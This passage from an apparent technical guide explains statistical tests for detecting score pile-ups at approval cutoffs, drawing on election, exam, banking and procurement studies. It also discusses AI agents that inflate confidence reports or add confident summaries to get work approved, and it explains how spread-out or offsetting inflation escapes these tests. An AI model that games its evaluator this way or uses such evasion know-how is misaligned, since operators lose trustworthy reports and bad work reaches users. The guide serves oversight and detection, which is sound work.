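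Suppose 240 items score 81. Then 250 of the 640 items at the three scores, or 39%, score 80. With $K=0.02$, the honest share is at most 34%, and 39% is still significantly higher. With $K=0.2$, the honest share could be 37.5%, and 39% is not significantly higher. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, $K$ can stay below 0.02 anywhere within two standard deviations of the average, so 0.2 would be far too large here. Even with $K=0$, $z$ is only about 3, compared with 5 in the binomial test, partly because some of the gamed items landed on 81 and raised the count that 80 is compared with.

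Frandsen applied the test to union elections and found evidence of manipulation. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019), a study of blood donors, suggests that Frandsen's test may be the better choice when a score takes only a moderate number of values. With more values, tests designed for continuous scores become reasonable. The second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) uses one on students' grade averages, which took 429 distinct values around the cutoff for academic probation. The two values nearest the cutoff held 208 and 67 students. That difference is highly significant in a binomial test, but the density test gave a p-value just below 10%. Tests that smooth over many scores react less to one crowded value, so they can miss gamers who land exactly there, but they are also less likely to mistake a common value for gaming.

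### McCrary's density test

The best-known test for a jump comes from *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007). To allow for a slope in the distribution, it estimates the height at the cutoff separately from the scores below and the scores above.

The analyst first makes a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which includes scores from both sides. The next step is to fit a line to the heights of the bins on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the cutoff and none to those further away than a distance $h$, called the bandwidth. Where each line meets the cutoff, it gives an estimated height, $\hat f^-$ from below and $\hat f^+$ from above. The test statistic is the difference between their logarithms,

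$$\hat\theta=\ln \hat f^+-\ln \hat f^-,$$

with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nh}\cdot\frac{24}{5}\left(\frac{1}{\hat f^+}+\frac{1}{\hat f^-}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of scores. If $\hat\theta$ is more than about two standard errors from zero, the jump is significant at the usual 5% level.

The bandwidth matters much more than the bin width. A wide bandwidth uses more data, but a straight line may fit the data poorly if the true shape is curved. Halving the bandwidth makes the standard error about 40% larger. McCrary found that bin width makes little difference as long as the bandwidth covers more than about ten bins. On the illustrative system's whole-number scale, that means more than ten points on each side of the cutoff, and a straight line may not stay accurate over that wide a range.

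McCrary tried the test on one case where sorting was unlikely and one where it was likely. The first used 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, with the Democratic candidate's margin as the score. Sorting was unlikely because voters can't easily coordinate to produce a narrow win. The estimated jump at the cutoff was $-0.060$ with a standard error of 0.108, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

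The other case used 35,052 roll-call votes in the House between 1857 and 2004. Members know how their colleagues vote and can trade support, and bills are more likely to reach the floor if their backers expect them to pass narrowly. The estimate was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, so the distribution was about 1.7 times as high just above 50% as just below. In the unsmoothed histogram, bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. This jump could arise without anyone miscounting a vote, and an approval system could show the same pattern if agents held back work they expected to fail.

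In both cases McCrary chose the bandwidth by eye. For the roll-call votes he used 0.03, about a quarter of the 0.114 that the automatic rule recommended, because the rule missed sharp features near 50%. This choice was sensible, but choosing by eye can let analysts pick a bandwidth that favors the answer they want.

### A test without bins

*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2020) presents a test that doesn't need a histogram. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of items at or below each score. This distribution rises steeply where scores are common and slowly where they are rare, so its slope at any score is the density of scores there. The test fits a smooth curve to the cumulative distribution on each side of the cutoff and compares the slopes of the two curves at the cutoff. The analyst has to choose a bandwidth but not a bin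 width.

A wide bandwidth can still bias the result. To correct for this, the accompanying software by default picks a bandwidth that suits a quadratic curve, then fits a cubic one over the same range and adjusts the standard error. *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) applies the test to 1,390 US Senate elections. The probability of a difference at least that large by chance was 0.10 without the correction and 0.38 with it. Another version of the test, which gains power by assuming that the two sides share the same curvature, gave 0.14. None of these is significant, but in a closer case the choice of version could determine whether the result is, so the operator should make that choice before seeing any results.

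Cattaneo and colleagues also tested Head Start, an American programme that in 1965 helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funds. The federal government had ranked counties using the 1960 census, so they had no realistic way to change their position. The test found no jump. Cattaneo and colleagues argue that McCrary's test can lose power here because it reduces the data to 24 bins on each side, while theirs uses several hundred counties. That comparison overstates the difference, since each bin summarises many counties. A better reason to prefer the newer test is that its users have one fewer choice to defend.

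Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, notes that all these smoothing methods struggle when the honest distribution has spikes or steps near the cutoff. Firmin's alternative takes the same number of nearest scores on each side and compares how far they extend from the cutoff. If scores are twice as dense above the cutoff, the same number will fit into about half the distance. In simulations with 500 or 1,000 scores, this test usually gave false alarms at close to the intended 5% rate. But in one especially rough distribution, the automatic rule for choosing the number of scores led to false alarms 62% of the time. The test of Cattaneo and colleagues gave too few alarms on smooth distributions and too many on rough ones, though it tended to be less affected by roughness.

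In large samples, the spacings test reliably finds scores that sit exactly on the cutoff, where the theory of confidence reports predicts gamed reports will land. It doesn't work on whole-number scores. If the cutoff is 80, the nearest scores at or above it would all be exactly 80 even in honest data, so their distance from the cutoff would be zero and the test would always show a jump.

| Scores | Suitable test | What it assumes about honest scores |
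|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, nearly flat around the cutoff | Exact binomial comparison | Neighbouring scores are equally common |
| Whole numbers on a slope | Frandsen | The slope is nearly straight over three scores |
| Many distinct values, large sample, and a need for the size of the jump as a ratio | McCrary | The distribution is smooth on each side |
| Many distinct values, as a general default | Cattaneo and colleagues | The distribution is smooth on each side |
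| Unrounded scores, with possible spikes at the cutoff | Firmin | The distribution is nearly flat among the closest scores on each side |

Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, object that the smoothing tests assume continuous scores and leave the analyst with too many choices. They divide the scores on each side of the cutoff using the proportions in Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many real datasets, and compare the two sides for symmetry. This leaves the analyst fewer decisions. But a distribution of ungamed scores that peaks at 70 isn't symmetrical around a cutoff of 80, so a difference between the sides doesn't necessarily mean gaming.

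Some systems approve work only if it meets the cutoffs on two scores, such as one for quality and one for safety. The two cutoffs form a boundary in two dimensions, and agents may push work over only one part of it. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the coin-toss idea to this case by checking whether items near each stretch of the boundary are evenly split between its two sides.

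### Estimating how many scores moved

Reviewers can estimate how many items gaming affected with the bunching estimator, which compares the observed counts with those a smooth distribution would have produced. A significant jump alone doesn't give this number, especially when gamed scores are spread over several points.

Suppose the operator has fixed the window at 76 to 83. The first step is to leave out those eight scores and fit a smooth curve to the counts at all the others, usually a polynomial such as

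$$\hat n_j=\beta_0+\beta_1 j+\beta_2 j^2+\dots+\beta_p j^p,$$

where $\hat n_j$ is the expected number of items at score $j$. Leaving out the window matters because a curve fitted to the pile-up would partly follow it. The operator then extends the curve across the gap and adds up the differences on each side:

$$\text{missing}=\sum_{j=76}^{79}(\hat n_j-n_j),\qquad \text{excess}=\sum_{j=80}^{83}(n_j-\hat n_j),$$

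where $n_j$ is the observed count.

| Scores | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 to 79 | 800 | 600 | −200 |
| 80 to 83 | 760 | 960 | +200 |

About 200 items appear to have moved over the cutoff. They make up 21% of the 960 approvals in the window and 25% of the 800 near misses that the curve predicts. The first figure describes the work that reached users, and the second describes how often agents in range of the cutoff crossed it. Neither figure shows which items moved. An item that scored 81 may have moved, but most items with that score probably didn't.

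The excess equals the shortage, which is reassuring because an item that moves up by a few points leaves one group and joins the other. If the excess were 200 and the shortage only 40, either the curve would be wrong or most of the extra approvals would have come from below 76 or from work that would never otherwise have been submitted. A large mismatch is a reason to look at the wider plot again, not to adjust the window until the two sums agree.

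### How the assumed curve affects the answer

*Specification Checks*, a guide to regression discontinuity methods, lists two assumptions behind this calculation, that items move in only one direction and that gaming leaves scores far from the cutoff unchanged. Even when both hold, the operator must also assume that the curve outside the window shows what would have happened inside it without gaming, and no data from the window can confirm this.

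If the expected counts are right, the number of moved items is between about 160 and 240, allowing for random variation. But honest scores might have a slight hump around 80, perhaps because one common kind of task tends to score there. The correct expected counts might then be 720 below the cutoff and 840 above it, which would lower the estimate from 200 to 120, well outside that range. A large enough hump would lower the estimate to zero.

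A straight line can miss a real hump, while a very flexible curve can create a false one by bending across the gap. The operator should repeat the estimate with a few reasonable curves and windows, chosen in advance, and report the whole range. Scores from before the cutoff existed, or from similar work that needed no approval, are a better guide than any polynomial to the shape the scores would have without gaming. If a modest change in the curve moves the estimate from 200 to 30, the jump test may still be convincing, but the size of the pile-up is largely a guess.

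### Gaming that leaves no jump

These methods detect only gaming that changes the number of scores at the cutoff. Agents that aim well above it, as the model in the Confidence Game often did, may be hard to detect. Suppose the same 200 near misses had been raised to around 85, with a typical error of three points. Only about seven would land on exactly 80. There would still be a shortage at 79, so the binomial test would compare roughly 150 items at 79 with 200 at 80, and $z$ would fall from 5 to 2.7. If the 200 items had come evenly from scores between 60 and 79, the shortage at 79 would be only ten items and $z$ would be less than 1.

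The same problem arises when an agent adds a confident summary to all its work. Every score rises by about four points, so the whole distribution shifts but stays smooth. Agents with poor control over their scores similarly spread out the excess.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. McCrary imagines teachers who mark exams that decide which pupils attend summer school. They fail some pupils who had just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who had just failed but would not benefit. The number of pupils on each side of the cutoff stays the same even though the teachers have changed many results. In a related case from Firmin's simulations, honest scores already had a step at the cutoff. Moving scores against the step flattened the distribution, so the tests that compare nearby scores detected a jump less often than they had without manipulation.

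### When a small sample finds nothing

Suppose the illustrative system had handled a tenth as many items, with 15 scoring 79 and 25 scoring 80. The ratio is the same as before, but 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The data are consistent with no jump, and also with almost three times as many items at 80 as at 79.

A binomial test needs about 125 items scored 79 or 80 to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 250 to 150. It needs about 3,500 if gaming makes 80 only 10% more common than 79. Splitting the log by agent, task and week may therefore leave most of the pieces with too few items to detect any gaming.

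This problem is common in published research. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, examined 45 tests using data from 36 studies. More than 44% of the tests could not rule out a jump of 50%. To bring that share below 5%, a reader would have to treat a jump of 350% as negligible.

Fitzgerald recommends an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any jump is small. The operator first chooses the largest ratio that would be harmless, say 1.5, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the heights on either side of the cutoff. The jump counts as negligible only if the whole interval lies between $1/1.5$ and 1.5. McCrary's House elections pass, with an interval from about 0.79 to 1.13. The small sample above fails, because its interval runs from 0.97 to 2.85. Neither jump is statistically significant, so a report of "no significant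 jump" would not distinguish the two cases.

### Searching for money launderers below an alert threshold

In banking, criminals have an incentive to stay below a threshold rather than clear it. Banks' software raises an alert when a transaction reaches a secret threshold, so a criminal who learned the figure could split a large sum into payments just below it, a practice known as smurfing. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, used the bunching estimator to check whether the thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, had leaked. A leak should produce too many transactions just below the threshold and too few above it.

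They took the logarithm of each amount, because the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, and placed the threshold at the edge of a bin. They fitted a polynomial to the bins, excluding one bin below the threshold and up to three above it. They added the excess below the threshold to the shortage above it and expressed the total as a percentage of all transactions. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 10,000 new samples from the data with replacement and repeated the calculation on each. They counted smurfing as detected if at least 95% of these estimates were above zero.

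Before relying on the method, Jensen and colleagues tested it on simulated transactions with a known amount of smurfing. They did this for two kinds of transaction, one with about 50,000 a year and the other with about 250,000. These are the results with two bins excluded above the threshold, as percentages of all transactions, with the lower confidence limit in brackets:

| Data | Less common type | More common type |
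|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no smurfing | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| Simulated, 0.1% of transactions split | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% of transactions split | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| Real bank data | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |

When 0.5% of transactions were split, the method detected smurfing in both types with every window. When 0.1% were split, it detected smurfing with two of the three windows in the larger dataset and with none in the smaller one. It found no smurfing in the real data with any window, although one estimate for the more common type came close, at 0.12 with a lower limit of −0.01.

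Jensen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a leak, but note that this can't prove the system is effective. For the less common type, the evidence is weaker than the simulations suggest. An estimate of −3.22% means there were fewer transactions than expected below the threshold and more than expected above it. Smurfing can't explain that pattern, which most likely arose because the polynomial didn't match the real distribution. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of transactions raised the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the real data could contain smurfing on that scale without making the estimate positive. The simulated amounts also followed a bell curve exactly, so a polynomial was easier to fit to them than to the bank's data.

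The result for the more common type is more informative, because smurfing of 0.5% would have raised that estimate by about the same amount, and the actual estimate was close to zero. Smurfing of 0.1% would have raised it by only 0.3 points and could easily have gone unnoticed.

The bank also stopped using the threshold for the less common type in 2020 or 2021, so Jensen and colleagues could compare transactions before and after the change without assuming a curve. They compared the month before the change with the same month a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 26% of the time. But if the 50,000 transactions a year were spread evenly, each month had only about 4,200, and a gap would have to be roughly three percentage points to be significant, much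 more than smurfing of 0.5% would cause. Comparisons over longer periods did find differences, which the researchers attribute to Covid-19 lockdowns.

Even a precise null result wouldn't prove that the threshold was still secret. The bank didn't flag every transaction above it, and other rules flagged some below it, so a launderer who knew the threshold might have gained little by staying under it.

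Jensen and colleagues recommend simulating each new case with its own figures. An operator of an approval system can do this by moving a known number of scores over the cutoff in data believed to be free of gaming, then checking how often the estimator detects the change. In the illustrative system, the estimator should detect about 50 moved items four times out of five if the assumed curve is right. If the simulation shows that it takes 300 moved items to reach that detection rate, finding no pile-up is very weak evidence against the 200 that the operator is worried about.

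## Telling gaming apart from other causes of a pile-up

Inflated scores are only one possible cause of a significant jump at 80. Scores may also pile up there because 80 is a round number, because agents did extra honest work to reach it, or because they stopped working once they had. The log may omit failures, or the scoring formula may produce some values more often than others. Each cause leaves a somewhat different pattern, so a reviewer can often tell them apart by comparing the jump at 80 with the pattern at other scores, or in groups or periods where approval didn't depend on reaching 80.

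### Round numbers

Language models tend to report round numbers even when nothing depends on the number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. The most common value was 90 for two Llama 4 models, 95 for GPT-5.2 and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the approval cutoff were 90, more than a third of the Llama models' reports would fall exactly on it, although nobody had told the models about a cutoff.

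Poor accuracy at the spike doesn't prove gaming either. Only 79% of the answers that Gemini gave a confidence of 100 were correct, even though a high score brought it no benefit.

If a spike at a cutoff of 90 comes from a habit of using round numbers, similar spikes should appear at other round values, and the spike should stay at 90 when the cutoff moves to 87. Gaming should produce neither pattern. Choosing an unusual scale may not remove the habit, since Dai and Wang found that it persisted on ranges such as 0 to 73. A new scale can also change the scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), where only the numerical scale varied, 14.2% of AI judges' scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on a five-point scale, after conversion to a common range. An operator who changes the scale and the cutoff together therefore won't know which change moved the scores.

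People also aim for round numbers, and sometimes reach them by real effort. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a study of 9.8 million marathon finishing times, found bunching at round times such as four hours. Runners planned for these times and adjusted their effort near the finish. Explicit rewards such as qualifying times couldn't explain the pattern.

### Honest work aimed at the cutoff

Honest repairs change the counts near the cutoff in the same way as inflated scores do, but the repairs should also improve results on something the score doesn't measure.

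A pile-up can reflect both real improvement and gaming, as it did in English hospitals. From 2004 they had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in the distribution of waiting times at four hours. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. But hospitals also admitted more patients to meet the target. These extra admissions led to no significant inpatient treatment, which suggests that many were made only to end the recorded wait.

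Gruber and colleagues then examined whether shorter waits or changes in admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on how severely ill patients were, but its effect on admissions was similar across these groups. Its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, while waits fell by similar amounts. The fall in deaths varied with severity and not with crowding, so shorter waits were probably the reason. These estimates assume that the patients whom hospitals moved under the four-hour line were otherwise like the rest, which the researchers could check only for recorded characteristics.

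When agents honestly stop at the cutoff, the shortage is in the higher scores. For example, if agents that would have reached 88 stop at a cutoff of 80, there are fewer scores around 88 but no shortage at 79. Inflating near misses instead causes a shortage just below the cutoff. If some agents stop early and others inflate, there are shortages on both sides of the pile-up.

### Missing failures and uneven formulas

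A gap just below the cutoff can also appear because the failures are missing from the data. Education Week (2011) describes gaps just below 1000, 1100 and 1200 in scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Students who had just missed a round number were more likely to retake the exam, and the database didn't show their earlier scores. Pope and Simonsohn (2011), in *Round Numbers as Goals*, interpret this as people working harder to finish just above a round number. The students did nothing wrong, and a log of every attempt would have included the missing scores.

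Missing records can create a pile-up even when nobody can alter a score. In Romania, a ministry computer ranks pupils for secondary school, and the admission cutoff is the score of the last pupil to get in. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, re-examined data on pupils' later exam results. In towns with only two schools, the data included 31% fewer pupils just below the cutoff than just above it. Pupils who missed the better school were probably less likely to take the later exam, so more of them were missing from the data. Among the most selective schools, where almost everyone takes that exam, the difference was only about 1%.

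If failing scores are missing from the records, there should be too few scores below the cutoff but no matching spike at the cutoff, and the shortage should disappear once the operator restores the missing scores. In an approval system, the most likely reasons for missing scores are that they were overwritten, as in the earlier retrying example, or that a dashboard leaves out withdrawn work.

A scoring formula can also produce spikes if it converts raw marks to a final scale unevenly. On one New York biology exam in 2004, raw marks of 57 and 58 both became a final score of 77. That score appeared on 1,820 exams, compared with 915 at 76 and 917 at 78. This is an average of 910 exams for each of the two raw marks, which is in line with the neighbouring scores. Other formulas skip values. If no item can score exactly 80, everything that would have scored 80 appears at a neighbouring score. The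 conversion table causes these spikes and gaps, so they appear whether or not an agent gains from passing.

### Choosing the score or only choosing when to act

Many reviewers assume that if agents can't control their scores exactly, chance will put similar numbers on each side of the cutoff. Ishihara and Sawada show that this isn't enough. Let $R^*$ be the score an item would have received if nothing depended on the cutoff $c$, and let $R$ be the score on record. In one of their examples, a teacher gains $\beta$ from passing a student and pays $\kappa$ for each point added. The teacher raises a failing score to exactly $c$ when

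$$\beta \ge \kappa\,(c-R^*),$$

and leaves every other score alone. If a pass is worth 4 to the teacher and each point costs 1, scores from 76 to 79 become 80.

The teacher in this example can choose which side of the cutoff the recorded score lands on (precise control), which creates the spike at 80. The teacher can also choose to act only on scores that would otherwise fail (precise decision), which creates the gap below 80. An agent that resubmits work only after it fails has precise decision but not precise control.

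Suppose 200 items would honestly receive each score from 60 to 99. Agents resubmit half of the items that fail, and the new scores fall evenly across the whole range. Each score below 80 loses 100 items and gains 50, leaving 150. Each score from 80 up gains 50, making 250. These are the same counts at 79 and 80 that looked so suspicious in the earlier coin-toss test, yet no agent could aim for 80. The difference is that 81 and 90 also have 250 items. A step like this suggests retrying or missing failures, whereas a narrow spike suggests that someone could choose the score. (A noisy evaluator can blur a spike into a broad hump, so its absence doesn't rule out deliberate inflation.)

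Ishihara and Sawada call manipulation harmless when it involves neither power, meaning that researchers can still compare items on either side of the cutoff. This kind of manipulation may still do an operator a lot of harm. For example, an agent might add a confident summary to all its work, and some of the bad work would pass as a result.

They also prove that a smooth distribution rules out both powers if everyone who has either power uses it in the same direction. A second cutoff that the reviewer doesn't know about can break this condition. If scores below 75 carry a penalty, some agents might hold unfinished work at 79 to get a reviewer's help while others lift theirs to 80. The two groups could cancel out and leave no jump.

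### Comparing the cutoff with scores, groups and periods where it decides nothing

A placebo cutoff is a score at which the system makes no decision. Suppose 200 items score 69 and 300 score 70, and nothing happens at 70. The count there rises by a factor of 1.5, against 1.67 at the real cutoff, where 150 items score 79 and 250 score 80. Dividing the second ratio by the first leaves 1.11. The logarithm of 1.11 is about 0.11, and its standard error is

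$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{300}}\approx 0.14.$$

The jump at 80 was five standard deviations from what a fair coin would produce, but less than one standard error from the jump at 70, a round number that isn't a cutoff. With only one placebo, the comparison still depends on the shape of the distribution at 70, so it helps to test 60 and 90 as well. If the cutoff is round, the placebos should be too, because a smooth count at 83 can't be used to detect a preference for multiples of ten.

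The reviewer can also check the same score in a group that gains nothing from crossing the threshold, such as outputs that always go to a reviewer. A pile-up caused by rounding or an uneven formula should appear in both groups. Choosing the comparison group requires care, because an agent with no financial stake may still try to get the work approved.

If cutoffs differ between groups or change over time, the reviewer can check whether the pile-up moves with them. An operator can run the same test on a software agent by rerunning it with a new cutoff. If the pile-up follows the cutoff, round numbers and quirks of the scoring formula are not the main cause. But the pile-up would also follow the cutoff if agents honestly worked to reach it, honestly stopped once they had, or resubmitted after failing. The test can therefore show that the cutoff causes the pile-up, but not that the scores are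 false.

An operator can help distinguish gaming from honest effort by removing the ability to alter scores while keeping the reward for passing. Honest effort would still be worthwhile, so the pile-up it causes should remain. Abolishing the cutoff would end both responses, so reviewers would learn less about which had occurred.

### The New York Regents exams

Most high-school students in New York must pass the Regents exams to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and in the 2000s the important cutoffs were 55 and 65, depending on the diploma and the year a student started. Teachers graded exams from their own schools, though not necessarily from their own students. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million core-subject exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

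Dee and colleagues based their window on the grading rules rather than the scores. The rules required a second marking of mathematics and science exams that scored 60 to 64, and many principals also asked for one at 50 to 54. The researchers fitted a curve to the counts outside these ranges to estimate the expected counts inside them. Teachers appeared to have inflated 5.7% of all exams, and 43.9% of those close enough to a cutoff for a small change to matter. The shortage below each cutoff was about the same size as the excess at or just above it.

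Most innocent explanations fit the evidence badly. The researchers ruled out retaking by using only first attempts, and they corrected for uneven conversion tables. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only graders had the tables. City students in grades three to eight also took exams with important cutoffs, but the state graded those centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

The second marking was a more serious alternative explanation, because honest teachers might have been correcting mistakes. Honest corrections would lower some scores and raise others, so they should leave extra exams on both sides of the range that teachers re-marked. But the distribution was smooth just below 50, and in mathematics and science nearly all of the excess lay at exactly 55 and 65. English exams provided another test. One extra essay point typically added four points to the final score,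 so raising a 60 gave only a 64, which still failed. Honest correction would have moved some exams from 60 to 64 and partly refilled the gap at 64, but that gap was, if anything, larger than at 61 to 63.

(A system that rescores only its near misses has a similar bias even if every correction is accurate, because it fixes the errors that kept work out and leaves those that let work in.)

Two reforms then removed teachers' means of inflating scores. In May 2011, three months after newspapers reported the pile-up, the state banned schools from re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot that had teachers from other schools grade the exams at central sites, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools used central grading. The table gives the estimated share of exams near the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated.

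| June exams | Schools that joined the pilot in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central grading in pilot schools | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | None apparent | None apparent |

The newspaper reports could explain part of the fall in 2011, but they can't easily explain 2012, when inflation all but disappeared in the pilot schools and hardly changed elsewhere. Schools didn't join the pilot at random, but the two groups had similar earlier results. Students had as much reason to pass after the reforms as before, so if their own effort had caused the pile-up, it should have remained. Because the reforms came in sequence, nobody can tell whether central grading would have been enough without the ban.

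Neither federal targets nor bonuses explained which teachers inflated scores. Inflation was about as common in schools that had met federal targets as in those that had missed them. In a randomised experiment that tied bonuses partly to Regents results, teachers inflated 41.3% of near-cutoff exams in schools with bonuses and 44.2% in schools without. A reviewer who assumed that teachers in the schools without bonuses had nothing to gain would have seen a similar pile-up in both groups and wrongly dismissed gaming. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

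They compared students near the cutoff with higher-scoring students, before and after the reforms, to estimate the effect of an inflated pass. An inflated pass raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, but this estimate (standard error 5.1) falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. After the reforms, many students who would once have received an inflated pass retook the exam, and some learned enough to score well above 65. The inflated passes had helped students who might otherwise have dropped out, but had let others skip the study they needed for harder courses.

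In an earlier version of the study, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) reported larger effects, a 21.9-point rise in graduation and an 11.0-point fall in meeting the requirements for the advanced diploma. They also found larger graduation benefits for poorer students and for students who had scored higher on earlier tests. The 2019 version found only weak evidence of a difference by earlier scores.

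### Moving thresholds in Colombian procurement

In Colombian public procurement, estimates below the cutoff are the favourable ones. A public body that estimates a purchase at or under its small-purchase threshold can use a five-day procedure with few requirements. A second threshold, ten times higher, determines when it may have to hold an open tender. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, October 2026) used these thresholds to separate responses to the rule from a preference for round numbers.

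The law sets both thresholds in monthly minimum wages, with five levels that depend on the buyer's budget. The tender threshold runs from 280 to 1,000 minimum wages. The minimum wage changes every January, by 3.5% to 23% a year over the period, so the thresholds in pesos change too, while round peso amounts stay the same. For buyers with the smallest budgets, the small-purchase threshold was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

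Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño matched about 512,000 purchases from 2015 to 2026 to the buyer's threshold for the year of purchase. They divided each purchase's estimated value by the threshold, so that every cutoff became 1, and counted purchases in bins 1% wide. They estimated the expected counts by fitting a curve to the bins outside the range from 0.95 to 1.04. There were 49,631 more purchases than expected in the last 5% below the small-purchase threshold, and this excess made up 86% of all purchases there. The excess below the tender threshold was 3,157, or 63%.

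They then looked for a pile-up where the rule predicted none. The figures below give the excess as a multiple of the number expected in a single bin.

| Comparison | Small-purchase threshold | Tender threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own threshold, same year | 30.8 | 8.4 |
| Same, without exact multiples of a million pesos | 31.6 | 7.7 |
| Previous year's threshold | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Thresholds of other budget levels, on average | −0.9 | −0.4 |
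| Consulting contracts at the buyer's own threshold | 26.2 | −0.3 |
| Direct contracts, which have no value limit | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The consulting row is especially informative because the tender threshold doesn't affect these contracts. Below the lower threshold they go through the small-purchase procedure, and above it they go to a separate contest whatever their value. Consulting contracts piled up at the lower threshold but not at the tender threshold.

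Direct contracts showed a small excess, mostly at the exact value of the threshold. Buyers seem to use that value as a convenient budget figure even when the threshold doesn't bind them. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño think this could account for roughly a tenth of the main estimates. To check the fitted curve, they also predicted the counts expected without gaming from purchases by buyers with larger budgets, at the same peso values and in the same year. For the two budget levels where this was possible, the excess was about a fifth larger than with the curve.

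The thresholds clearly cause the pile-up, but it is harder to tell how buyers got under them. If buyers had only lowered the estimates for slightly larger purchases, the shortage of purchases above each threshold would match the excess below it. The shortage up to 1.5 times the threshold accounts for 80% of the excess at the tender threshold, but only 31% at the small-purchase threshold. The researchers estimate that splitting large purchases explains little of the rest. Some buyers may have moved purchases from other procedures, and some may have bought less to stay under the limit, which involves no false estimate.

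Changes after the award are more suggestive. Of the contracts piled up below the tender threshold, 46.2% later grew past it, which is possible because the law allows additions of up to half the original value. The piled-up purchases attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 just above the threshold, but ordinary purchases of the same value had about as few, so the gap mostly reflects the easier procedure. Below the small-purchase threshold, 28.7% of the piled-up purchases went to a supplier that the buyer used regularly, compared with 22.2% of ordinary purchases of the same value. This is consistent with favouritism, but a buyer in a hurry might also call a familiar supplier.

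The main weakness is that the buyers themselves declared the thresholds for 93% of the purchases. In the small group where the researchers could work out the threshold from budget data alone, the pile-ups were smaller but still clear, at 19.0 and 5.7.

Chile's purchases had piled up below a threshold of 2,000 tax units (an inflation-linked unit), which a reform abolished in 2024. The researchers found no excess there in 2025 and 2026. This confirms that the threshold had caused the pile-up, but it doesn't show whether false estimates or honest planning produced it, because the reform removed the reason for both.

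### What each pattern allows a reviewer to conclude

A reviewer who finds a pile-up can work through the explanations in this order, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. **Restore the missing records and look at first attempts.** If the jump disappears, its cause was retrying or lost failures. The reviewer can't conclude that anyone falsified a score, though repeated attempts may still have let bad work through.
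2. **Check the scoring formula and several placebo cutoffs.** If similar jumps appear where the system decides nothing, the jump at the real cutoff is not evidence of gaming. If the real one is clearly larger, only the difference needs explaining.
3. **Compare groups or periods with different cutoffs.** If the pile-up follows the cutoff, the cutoff is causing it. The reviewer can say that agents, evaluators or operators are responding to the rule, but not yet that they are gaming it. If the pile-up stays put, the likely causes are round numbers, the formula or another rule at the same score.
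4. **Find where the extra items came from.** A shortage well above the cutoff points to agents that stop early. A shortage just below it fits both inflation and honest improvement.
5. **Take away the means of changing the score and keep the reward for passing.** If the pile-up vanishes while similar work under the old arrangement still shows it, the reviewer has strong evidence that someone was using those means to lift scores. If it remains, the cause may be honest effort or a method that the change didn't block.
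6. **If the means can't be removed, check the work itself.** Until then, the most the reviewer can report is a response to the cutoff of a certain size, with no finding about whether the approved work is good or which agent is responsible.

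## Checking approved work against independent evidence

To judge a particular item, a reviewer needs evidence that didn't go into its score, because the distribution of scores can show that too many items passed but not which ones. In the bunching example, a reviewer who rejected all 960 approvals between 80 and 83 would catch the 200 or so that had moved over the cutoff, but would also reject about 760 that hadn't. An item that moved isn't necessarily bad, since work that deserved 79 is nearly as good as work that deserved 80. An item well above the cutoff may be worthless if it scored 95 because of a flaw in the evaluator.

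An operator can get independent evidence by scoring the work again, running a second evaluator, auditing a random sample, or reading the record of how the agent did the work. These checks are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though judge models have made reading the records much cheaper.

### Scoring the work again

Rescoring the work with the same evaluator removes the benefit of a lucky first score, but it can't expose an error that the evaluator makes every time.

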